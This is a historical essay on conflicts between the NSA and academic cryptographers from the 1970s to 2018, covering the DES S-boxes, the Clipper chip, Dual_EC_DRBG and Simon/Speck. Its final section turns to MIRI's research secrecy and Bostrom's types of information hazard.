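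By then the NSA was trying to gain more control over such grants. In April 1977 two of its officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, told the NSF that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF staff answered that they had checked two years earlier and learned that no such directive covered research. The two officials said they would have to get a law passed. The NSF did agree to let NSA experts comment on the technical quality of proposals. Three weeks later Corry wrote as if the NSF had also agreed to consider the proposals' security implications, which it had not.

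In July the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member, Joseph Meyer. He warned that publishing articles on encryption might break arms export laws, and that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect." He gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative. Inman became the agency's director the day Meyer wrote the letter.

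Rivest stopped sending out copies of the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. Hellman wrote to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, accepting that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now needed encryption too, and that weak commercial ciphers themselves endangered national security. Hellman had earlier tried to avoid subjects that worried the NSA, but its staff would not tell him what they were, which made it hard for researchers to censor themselves sensibly.

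Schwartz concluded that Hellman could legally publish, though nobody had tested the export law in court. He added that Stanford would defend Hellman if the government prosecuted him, but could not go to jail for him. Three days later, on 10 October 1977, the IEEE held its symposium at Cornell University as planned. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig had wanted to present their own papers, but after talking to their families they agreed to stand on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, because a tenured professor could more easily survive a long court case. The government took no action, and the MIT group resumed mailing its paper.

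In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the President's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought a narrower system of prepublication review might be lawful with proper safeguards. Their opinion would have reassured researchers, but it stayed unpublished until a House subcommittee put it on the record in February 1980. Inman told the subcommittee that he disagreed with the opinion and that people hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken.

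### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The NSA had much firmer legal power over people who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can require the Patent Office to withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. In fiscal year 1979 the office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders. Only 43 of these orders applied to applications not already marked as classified, so an outside inventor had little reason to expect one.

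George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on 21 April 1978 for a cipher device he had developed partly with an NSF grant. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he discussed the device with anyone but federal agents. The order did not say why the device was dangerous, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal. Davida also had to name everyone who had seen his work, although a department secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it. His chancellor protested, newspapers reported the case, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June.

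At about the same time, three inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. The order lasted until October, and they got their patent in 1980. Inman observed that the order also brought them excellent publicity, since customers could conclude that a device the NSA had tried to suppress must be good.

Inman blamed Davida's order on a mid-level employee who had tried to restrict a kind of work that researchers had already published. Inman had approved the Seattle order himself because his staff disagreed about the threat and he believed in erring on the side of national security when in doubt. Judge Warren reasoned similarly in the *Progressive* case a few months later, and neither man estimated how likely the harm was.

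Inman also said that Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. That was true, so the law was a poor way to keep ideas from foreign governments, which could read the journals. The NSA afterwards required a board of senior employees to approve each request for an order. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

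### Who would pay for Adleman's research?

On 14 August 1980 an NSF official told Adleman by phone that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. The next day Inman called and offered NSA money instead. Adleman had not applied to the NSA, and he feared that it would classify his results. Rivest, whose own proposal had also interested the agency, was shocked that it wanted to pay for such basic computer science.

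Inman told *Science* that the NSA was starting to fund outside research and that these two proposals had looked like good ones to start with. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives a further reason. In letters to the NSF that summer, Inman had said the NSA believed that publishing the results openly would probably do serious harm to national security, so Adleman's suspicion was reasonable.

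The NSF decided to keep supporting cryptography, but with conditions. The grant it approved for Adleman in December 1980 required him to tell the foundation about any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest's grant. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

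### The voluntary review scheme

Inman had first hoped for a law. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and indicated that he would like powers similar to those the Atomic Energy Act gave over nuclear information. The timing was bad. Johnson (1998), in the NSA history *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, writes that most cryptologists remember the 1970s as "a scarcely mitigated disaster", with shrinking budgets and revelations of improper spying. Congress also wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and Inman's bill made no progress.

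The NSA's comparison of cryptography with nuclear weapons had also failed to persuade anyone. Boak, one of the officials who had visited the NSF, admitted in his lectures for NSA newcomers that the agency's attempts to draw the comparison were "half-hearted" (*A History of U.S. Communications Security*, 1981). He wrote that the public saw no comparable danger in ciphers, and that people had published bomb designs despite the atomic energy law. The House committee found no evidence that private ideas about cryptography were born classified.

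Inman turned to persuasion. After the order on Davida's device, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida himself and the NSA's general counsel. They first met in March 1980. None of the academics had a security clearance, so they agreed to assume, without seeing the evidence, that some publications might endanger national security. They then voted seven to one to consider a system for restraining publication.

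The NSA wanted restraint for two main reasons. American research might alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their ciphers or supply them with better ones, depriving the NSA of intelligence. The research might also expose methods that the United States used to protect its own messages. Replacing these methods would be slow, since some American cipher machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War. Boak considered the second danger less likely.

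The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Early in 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial, which worked as follows:

1. After consulting the professional societies, the NSA would decide which areas of research it wanted to see and invite authors to submit papers.
2. An author who chose to take part would send the manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time.
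3. The NSA would return it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it proposed, and explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the President's science adviser three.
5. The author and the journal would decide what to do. Neither had to take part or comply, and the scheme had no penalty for refusing.

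Landau adds that the committee members would have top security clearances and that the NSA would not have to follow their advice. In Gregory Breit's arrangement of 1940, scientists had read the uranium papers and decided which ones to delay. With the cryptography papers, the NSA read them first, but the author made the final decision. Authors also kept their place in the journal's queue, so they did not have to fear losing credit as the physicists had.

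Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought the NSA should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others." He argued that nobody could separate basic research in cryptography from directly usable knowledge, and he had told Congress that a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

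### Forty-six papers

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the scheme and judged that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome in both cases. Landau, writing at about the same time, counted 35 papers and "minor changes" to two. On either count the NSA objected to about one paper in twenty, which suggests that it used the scheme with restraint.

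These figures do not count work that authors chose not to submit. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged its authors to send papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had. The American Mathematical Society forwarded the agency's requests without endorsing them. An advisory panel to the NSF called the scheme "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to make American scientists less able and willing to do such research.

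*Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a report for the Commerce Department by Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), likewise predicted that existing policy would discourage researchers from working on related ideas. The best early evidence suggested otherwise. Landau found that cryptology proposals to the NSF had grown by 10 per cent, the same rate as in other branches of theoretical computer science, but she thought two years was too short a period to settle the matter.

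The NSA was not satisfied either. It disliked the precedent, and it disliked that journals considered papers while its own staff were still reading them. Above all, it feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would be published before it could object. A voluntary scheme offered little protection, because a researcher with such a result would have the most to gain from publishing quickly. The RSA paper had been a blockbuster, and the NSA had missed it at the grant stage.

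### What IBM had kept quiet

Outsiders learned in the 1990s why IBM had never explained the S-boxes. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by the Israeli researchers Biham and Shamir (a co-inventor of RSA), described a powerful new way to attack ciphers. Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, revealed in 1994 that the team had known about the method by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. Explaining the S-boxes would have disclosed the method.

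An attacker who uses differential cryptanalysis gets a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen places. DES mixes message bits with key bits by an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Both messages meet the same key bits, so the key drops out when the attacker compares them:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

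The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key. For a given input difference, some output differences are much more likely than others. In the first S-box, for example, the input difference 110100 can lead to only 8 of the 16 possible output differences, and one of these occurs for 8 of the 32 input pairs with that difference. The attacker uses the most likely differences to predict a pattern across the rounds. If the final outputs differ as predicted, the pair probably followed the pattern, and the attacker can deduce some of the key.

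IBM chose its S-boxes to make such a pattern very unlikely. The best remaining pattern for an attacker requires two different sets of inputs to three neighbouring S-boxes to produce the same outputs in every second round. The chance of this in any one of those rounds is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. It must happen in six rounds, so the overall chance is about 1 in 234⁶, or 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴. Biham and Shamir estimated that they would need roughly that many chosen messages to break DES, and no real target would encrypt so many for an attacker. With only eight rounds, Biham and Shamir could break the cipher in a few minutes on a personal computer.

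Coppersmith writes that the IBM team kept silent after talking to the NSA because explaining the S-boxes would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Outsiders rediscovered the attack about fifteen years later. In the meantime, the Japanese company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL that proved vulnerable to it. The silence may well have helped the NSA read foreign messages, though the agency has published nothing that would show how many. Because of the silence, civilian designers also built avoidable weaknesses into their ciphers, and cryptographers suspected the S-boxes of a flaw they did not have.

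The critics were right about the key. The internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes shows that the agency tried to get IBM to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so losing eight bits made this attack 256 times easier. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The same machine would have needed more than a year and a half for an equivalent search of 64-bit keys.

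Inman now says the aim was to protect people and companies against everyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. That policy is defensible but hard to reconcile with his denial in 1979. It also explains why the NSA could both strengthen the S-boxes and shorten the key, because anyone might find a mathematical shortcut, but only a rich government could afford to search for the key at the time.

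The experts who worked in secret had not anticipated every attack on DES. In the early 1990s the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed another one, linear cryptanalysis. Coppersmith wrote that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have protected DES better against it, but that as far as he could remember IBM had not used one.

### GCHQ's unused discovery

The other disclosure came from Britain in December 1997, when GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, revealed that its own staff had discovered public-key cryptography before the Americans. James Ellis had shown in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a practical method that was essentially RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson worked out the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key.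 GCHQ did not use any of this work. Ellis died a few weeks before the announcement, so he received no public credit for the idea in his lifetime.

Inman had hinted at something like this in 1980, when he told Congress that none of the public sector's ideas were new because the government "or some of its collaborators" had examined them all years before. But the government did not necessarily appreciate the ideas it had first. In his 1981 lectures, Boak put "invention" in quotation marks when he described public-key cryptography, and he was not yet ready to call it the wave of the future. He complained that the keys were long, that a single transmission error would spoil a message, and that a recipient could not tell who had sent it. Diffie and Hellman had already proposed digital signatures to address the last problem.

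GCHQ and the NSA already had secure ways to deliver keys, so they had little need of public-key cryptography. Early computers were also slow, which made the method less attractive to GCHQ in 1973 than it would be to an internet company in the 1990s. Hellman saw that businesses would need public-key cryptography because he was thinking about commercial computers in the mid-1970s, and publication brought the idea to the people who would use it.

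### Inman and Hellman look back

In 2014 Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the harm to intelligence had been less dramatic than he had feared. Foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt the new ciphers, and less of their traffic became unreadable than the NSA had projected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman added that people who used strong encryption often made mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages. Outsiders cannot check how much intelligence the NSA lost. In 1980 Inman said that members of the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication caused a loss, but he could not describe them in public.

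Slow adoption limited the early benefits as well. Better protection was needed even before the dispute began. Landau writes that the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973 using information from telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture. By 2014, however, RSA protected most encrypted internet traffic. Inman had come to share Hellman's old concern, citing the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design. He said that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect companies and the government.

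The outcome favours the academics, since their work became essential to ordinary commerce and the man who had tried to restrain it later wanted more of it. But they could not have known in 1977 that foreign governments would be so slow to use their work.

Hellman does not think the outcome vindicates how he made his decision. He recalls thinking, in the heat of the argument, "Forget about what's right," and that the dispute would give him more influence on society than he would ever have again. He went along with that thought. He recognised the danger years later, while watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat. Hellman thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it. He would still have done most of what he did, but he vowed never to make a decision that way again.

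### Why the scheme faded

The review scheme lasted about a decade. Inman says it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. In 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. An agency could read nearly all of those and talk to the people who wrote them. It could not do the same once companies around the world were designing ciphers for their products. Researchers abroad also had no reason to send it their work. Hellman also pointed out that scientists who could not publish a paper would give a hundred talks about it first.

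The NSA had other ways to influence the field. It got a promise from the Office of Naval Research, which funds university science, to coordinate grants with the agency. It also kept its influence over national standards, which mattered because companies were reluctant to sell ciphers that did not follow them. In 1993 the government used that influence to promote the Clipper chip, whose cipher it kept secret.

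## The secret Skipjack cipher, the Clipper chip and later distrust, 1993 to 2018

The Clipper chip was the government's response to a telephone encryption device that AT&T announced in 1992. The small box plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Sessions (1993), the director of the FBI, told the White House that the device was easy to use and cost about $1,000, half as much as the secure telephones that government agencies were buying. Officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. They persuaded AT&T to replace DES with a chip from the NSA, and in return the government planned to buy 9,000 devices for about $9 million.

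Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls that the NSA drew up the scheme in a hurry (*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, 2011). NIST (1994) told the Senate that the NSA had been developing the idea for about five years to meet the needs of law enforcement agencies. Both accounts may be right, since the NSA could have worked on the idea for years and still rushed to get it into AT&T's product.

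The White House announced the Clipper chip plan on 16 April 1993. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of keys so that the state can decrypt messages. Companies would get a stronger cipher than DES and permission to export it, which the government usually refused for strong encryption. The police would keep the access they already had to ordinary telephone calls.

### How the police would listen

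The chip's cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, 24 bits longer than the DES key, so an attacker would have to try about 17 million times as many keys. The NSA had classified the design as secret, and the manufacturer sealed it in tamper-resistant hardware to keep anyone from reading it out. Each chip also had a serial number and its own permanent key, called the unit key. Two federal agencies would each hold one part of every unit key, and neither part could be used without the other.

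Two telephones agreed on a new session key for each call. A chip would not decrypt anything until it received a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the session key encrypted with the sender's unit key (80 bits), the serial number of the sender's chip (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The checksum was calculated from the other data to expose a false field. The sender's chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips shared.

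A wiretap would work as follows:

1. The police intercept the call and its access field, and decrypt the field with the family key to get the serial number.
2. They send the serial number and proof of their legal authority to the two agencies, and each agency returns its part of the unit key.
3. They combine the parts and use the unit key to decrypt the session key.
4. They use the session key to decrypt the call, if necessary while the people are still talking.

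Anyone who stole the whole list of unit keys could listen to every Clipper telephone. If the government lost the list, the police could no longer listen to any of them. Sessions wrote that the procedures had to be flawless and had to "create a strong perception" that they were.

### Five experts and a secret cipher

To create that confidence, the President offered outside experts access to the cipher. NIST invited eleven, and six declined. The other five spent three days with the NSA's designers in June 1993 and then worked separately for some weeks. They met again for three days in July and published their findings on 28 July.

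Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, concluded that nobody would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. They assumed that the cost of computing halves every 18 months, and each halving lets an attacker search a key one bit longer for the same money. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to become as cheap to search as a DES key was in 1993. They also found no significant risk of a mathematical shortcut. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, ran tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, some of them based on suggestions from Martin Hellman, and checked the cipher against differential cryptanalysis.

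The reviewers' third conclusion was that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret, so it met Kerckhoffs's second requirement. They gave two reasons for keeping the design secret anyway. First, Skipjack used design techniques from the ciphers that protected classified information, and foreign governments could learn from them. Second, anyone who had the design could build a device that used Skipjack without sending a usable access field. Secrecy for this second reason protected police access but did not protect callers' privacy.

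The reviewers admitted that they could not repeat the NSA's evaluation, which would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the agency had done it. Dozens of NSA analysts had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year. If the NSA's account was complete, this was good evidence that the cipher was strong, but the five reviewers had largely trusted that account, and the public had to rely on their judgment. One of the five, David Maher, was also working on AT&T's Clipper telephone throughout the review.

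Critics wanted the open scrutiny that a published cipher gets. They also asked why criminals would use a telephone that the government had said it could tap, and whether anyone could keep such a valuable list of keys safe. Reviewing the cipher could not resolve these objections, and the reviewers left the rest of the system, including the access field, for a later report.

### Blaze forges the access field

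Blaze was able to test the system because the NSA was surprisingly open with him. Some of its staff came to Bell Laboratories to answer questions, and allowed him and his colleague Steven Bellovin to post a summary on the internet. The agency then invited him to its headquarters and gave him a prototype encryption card for computers, which contained a chip with the same access field as Clipper. Blaze asked to publish his findings, and the NSA agreed.

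In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) describes testing the chip without opening it or seeing Skipjack. He sent the card altered access fields and noted which ones it rejected. Changing a single bit was enough to cause a rejection. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's 16-bit checksum, not whether the field contained the real session key.

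A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. If a user makes up a random 128-bit string, it therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing as a valid field, and the user can test each guess on his own card. Blaze's card took 38 milliseconds per guess, so the average search would take

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

The recipient's chip would accept the forged field and decrypt the message normally, so the recipient would not have to cooperate or even know about the forgery. The police would find only a meaningless serial number and key.

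Blaze acknowledged that a 42-minute delay is far too long for a telephone call, but it matters much less for email or stored files. He built a file-encryption program that used the trick. A user with 60 cards could divide the search among them and finish in about 42 seconds.

Two people who both wanted to avoid the police had an even easier method. The sender could leave out the access field, because the receiver's chip would accept one that it had just generated itself.

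A 32-bit checksum would have stopped the forgery, because the same search would have taken more than five years on one card. NIST (1994) explained why the designers had settled for 16 bits. Communications engineers had at first opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the field could block a call, but then accepted one if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits. The designers had planned a 25-bit serial number but raised it to 32 bits so that several manufacturers could make chips, which left 16 bits for the checksum. Blaze suggested leaving 16 bits of the session key out of the field to make room for a 32-bit checksum. The police could recover the missing bits by trying all 65,536 possibilities, which he thought would take fast hardware a few seconds at most.

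NIST replied that the designers had fully understood such attacks and had judged the checksum good enough for telephones. The NSA had already added safeguards to the production version of the card. NIST also pointed out, correctly, that Blaze had not found a way to read users' messages. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it simpler to buy a different encryption device. This was a fair defence of the checksum, but the last point conceded one of the critics' main arguments against Clipper.

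Refusing Blaze a card would not have kept this weakness quiet for long. The length of the checksum was public, and Ken Shirriff had suggested in an online discussion group in January 1994 that someone might forge the field by trial and error. Blaze wrote his paper that April. Someone sent a copy to *The New York Times*, which put the story at the top of its front page. Some AT&T executives could not understand why an employee would publish it, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended him. Blaze recalls that his contacts at the NSA were "extremely good natured about it".

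### Public opposition and poor sales

Before adopting Clipper as a federal standard, NIST asked for public comments and received them from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals (Federal Register, 1994). In a statement on the decision, NIST said nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of those 298 comments, so they are better evidence of how well the opponents had organised than of public opinion.

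*Who Should Keep the Keys?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1994) reported a survey of 1,000 Americans for *Time* and CNN. Two-thirds said that the privacy of telephone calls was more important than preserving the police's ability to wiretap, and 80 per cent opposed Clipper after the pollsters described it. Most had probably never heard of the chip before, so their answers may have depended heavily on the description. A petition against Clipper collected 45,000 signatures.

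The government adopted the standard in February 1994 anyway. NIST (1994) stressed that Clipper did not replace DES. NIST also said that many opponents had misunderstood the plan or did not believe the standard would stay voluntary. The sceptics had some reason for doubt, because the government was using its own purchases to lower Clipper's price while restricting exports of competing products. If nearly every telephone came with the chip, a person with a different system might have nobody to make encrypted calls to.

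Supporters thought the critics were ignoring the victims of crime. Denning, one of the five reviewers, argued in *Crime and Crypto on Information Superhighway* that encryption prevents espionage and fraud but can also enable crime, and that Clipper was an attempt to serve both privacy and law enforcement. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, attributed the opposition to "romantic high-tech anarchism" in an article quoted in *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*.

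The dispute over the chip ended because customers did not buy the telephones. AT&T was the only company that sold a complete product with the chip. Blaze wrote in a photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for more than ten years. The programme was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

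Clipper probably failed mainly for reasons other than the forged checksum. Blaze himself thinks key escrow would have failed even with a better design. Encryption software was becoming almost free, while Clipper required a special chip that cost $26 once programmed. Foreign buyers also had little reason to want a telephone that American officials could tap. The government proposed several other forms of key escrow, including one for software, but gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules.

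The police did not lose their wiretaps as a result. In 2011 Blaze looked at the latest official figures, covering 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators had encountered encryption in six, and it had never prevented them from getting the evidence. He thinks they adapted by getting messages or keys from the computers at either end. The figures probably understate the problem, since they omit wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected encryption to defeat them. They also date from before popular messaging services encrypted conversations by default.

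### Outsiders finally see Skipjack

Skipjack survived Clipper because the military was using it. The National Research Council reported that a 1995 order for the Defense Department's messaging system specified 750,000 encryption products based on Fortezza, the final name of the card Blaze had tested. On 23 June 1998 the department announced that the NSA had declassified Skipjack. The department's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) said this would let companies develop reasonably priced software and smart cards that worked with Fortezza.

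Schneier (1998), an American cryptographer who had opposed Clipper, thought the department was taking credit for something it had to do. Most people who needed the messaging system did not have a working card, and the system could not use any other cipher. The NSA therefore had to put Skipjack into ordinary software, where anyone could reverse-engineer it, so it gained little by keeping the design classified. On either account, secrecy had become expensive because every user of a secret cipher needed special hardware.

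Cryptographers had waited five years for the design and began analysing it immediately. In *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) dated their first notes 25 June, one day after NIST put the description online. Within weeks they had a new kind of attack, which they called cryptanalysis with impossible differentials. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) gives the full version.

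Skipjack scrambles a block of four 16-bit words in 32 rounds. If two blocks differ only in their second word as they enter round 5, their fourth words will be identical after round 16, whatever the key. If two blocks differ only in their first word after round 28, working backwards shows that their fourth words must have differed after round 16. No pair of blocks can meet both conditions, so no key can turn the first kind of difference into the second.

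The attacker can use this to rule out keys. He collects pairs of encrypted messages and eliminates every key that would produce the impossible combination in the middle of the cipher. Against a version of Skipjack with 31 rounds, this eliminates about seven-eighths of all keys, and the attacker tries the rest one by one. The whole attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, a quarter of the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key. One version of the attack needs 2⁴¹ messages of the attacker's choice, or roughly 18 terabytes of data, all encrypted with the same key.

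The attack does not work on the full 32-round cipher, because eliminating the wrong keys takes longer than trying every key. The five reviewers were therefore right that Skipjack was strong, at least against any attack these researchers devised in the following years.

Schneier (1998), in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*, gave two possible explanations for such a narrow margin. Either the NSA had not known about the attack, and academics had discovered something the government's experts had missed, or it had known and could calculate exactly how many rounds it needed. Nobody outside the agency could tell which was true. Biham's group also found that removing three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations let them break all 32 rounds in seconds on a personal computer. This could mean that the designers had been lucky, or that they had placed every operation with great care.

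Skipjack had held up under attack by outsiders, while the access field had failed as soon as one of them had a card to test. Outside scrutiny only partly explains the difference. The NSA had decades of experience in designing ciphers and had assigned dozens of people to attack this one. The access field had the much less familiar task of making two people cooperate with an eavesdropper who took no part in their conversation. If NIST's account is right, the designers also knew about the weakness and accepted it. But the closed review had examined the cipher, the part the NSA did best, and postponed examining the access field.

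### The random-number generator

The NSA's next major dispute with outside cryptographers was over random numbers. Encryption programs need them to make keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others.

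The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The notation *sP* means *s* copies of *P* added together. Computing *sP* is easy, but there is no known practical way to recover *s* from *P* and *sP*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and at each step it computes its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*.

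This is safe only if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. Whoever chose the points could have picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person could then see an output, reconstruct *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the generator's next secret number, from which the attacker can compute every later output. Each output omits 16 bits, so the attacker has to try about 65,536 possibilities, as Blaze did with the checksum, but a computer can do this quickly.

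Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing anyone of planting a back door. The points in the standard came from the NSA, which had not shown how it chose them. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but NIST left the method and the NSA's points in place for another six years.

In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, to influence encryption standards and make commercial products easier to exploit, among other aims. *The New York Times* linked the programme to the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST advised people that month to stop using it. In December Reuters reported that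 the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product. NIST withdrew the generator in April 2014.

The NSA has never admitted to having *d*, and nobody outside the agency has proved that it does. In 2015 the NSA's director of research, Michael Wertheimer, wrote that the agency should have dropped its support as soon as researchers pointed out the danger, and called its failure to do so regrettable. He defended the rest of its work on standards. An intelligence agency might argue that this kind of back door is safer than a weak cipher, since only the holder of *d* can use it.

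A case that came to light in December 2015 weakens that argument. The American company Juniper Networks had used the generator in its firewalls with a different *Q*. Researchers found that somebody had secretly replaced this *Q* with another point in 2012, which would have let whoever chose the new point decrypt customers' traffic. The product already had a place for a back door, so the intruder did not have to design one.

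The affair also damaged NIST, which had run the open competition for AES and depended on foreign cryptographers' goodwill. In 2014 a panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary.

### Simon and Speck

In June 2013, the month the first Snowden stories appeared, the NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, designed for sensors and other small devices with little computing power. The agency had initially kept Skipjack's design secret, but outside cryptographers could study these ciphers from the start. Over the next five years they published dozens of papers on them, and none broke a full version.

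The NSA wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt the ciphers. Experts from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected that the agency had not properly explained its design choices, and some said openly that they did not trust it after Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2017 the NSA published more explanation, which critics found inadequate, and offered to drop the weaker versions. It said its analysts had studied the ciphers for years and that it firmly believed they were secure. In April 2018 the ISO group responsible for the standard voted to abandon them.

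The objectors thought that public attacks were not a sufficient test of a cipher when its designer might know attacks that nobody else did, as IBM and the NSA had with DES. But they had used that knowledge to make DES stronger. Nobody has found evidence of a deliberate weakness in Simon or Speck, so the delegates may well have turned down two sound ciphers.

Despite the rejection, a different ISO committee published standards later in 2018 that used both ciphers for radio tags. Distrust had also spread beyond governments. Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on cheap Android phones that were too slow for AES, and Linux developers had added the cipher to Linux for that purpose. After people objected to Speck's origin, Google designed an alternative, and the Linux developers removed Speck before the end of the year.

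## How AI safety groups adopted secrecy norms, 2010 to 2026

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its researchers feared that an advance in alignment might also help somebody build a dangerous system.

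In July 2010 a user of LessWrong, a forum that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had started, suggested that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it but not helped build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The argument was weak, and most readers would probably have forgotten it if the ban had not made it famous.

### Bostrom on hazards and openness

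Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave people with such worries a vocabulary. He classified hazards by how the information spreads and by the harm it does. *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects his definitions. Four kinds matter most for AI:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The trained contents of a dangerous AI model would be another example.
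- An idea hazard needs no details. In the 1930s, the bare idea of a chain reaction was enough to set a good physicist to work.
- An attention hazard arises when somebody points to information that is already available. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.
- A development hazard arises when progress in a field makes people more capable, and the new capability does harm whether or not anyone intended it. A faster way to train AI systems could have this effect.

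The physicists of 1939 were trying to keep results from one government, but a group that takes a development hazard seriously has to withhold results from nearly everyone, because even well-meaning laboratories might move too fast.

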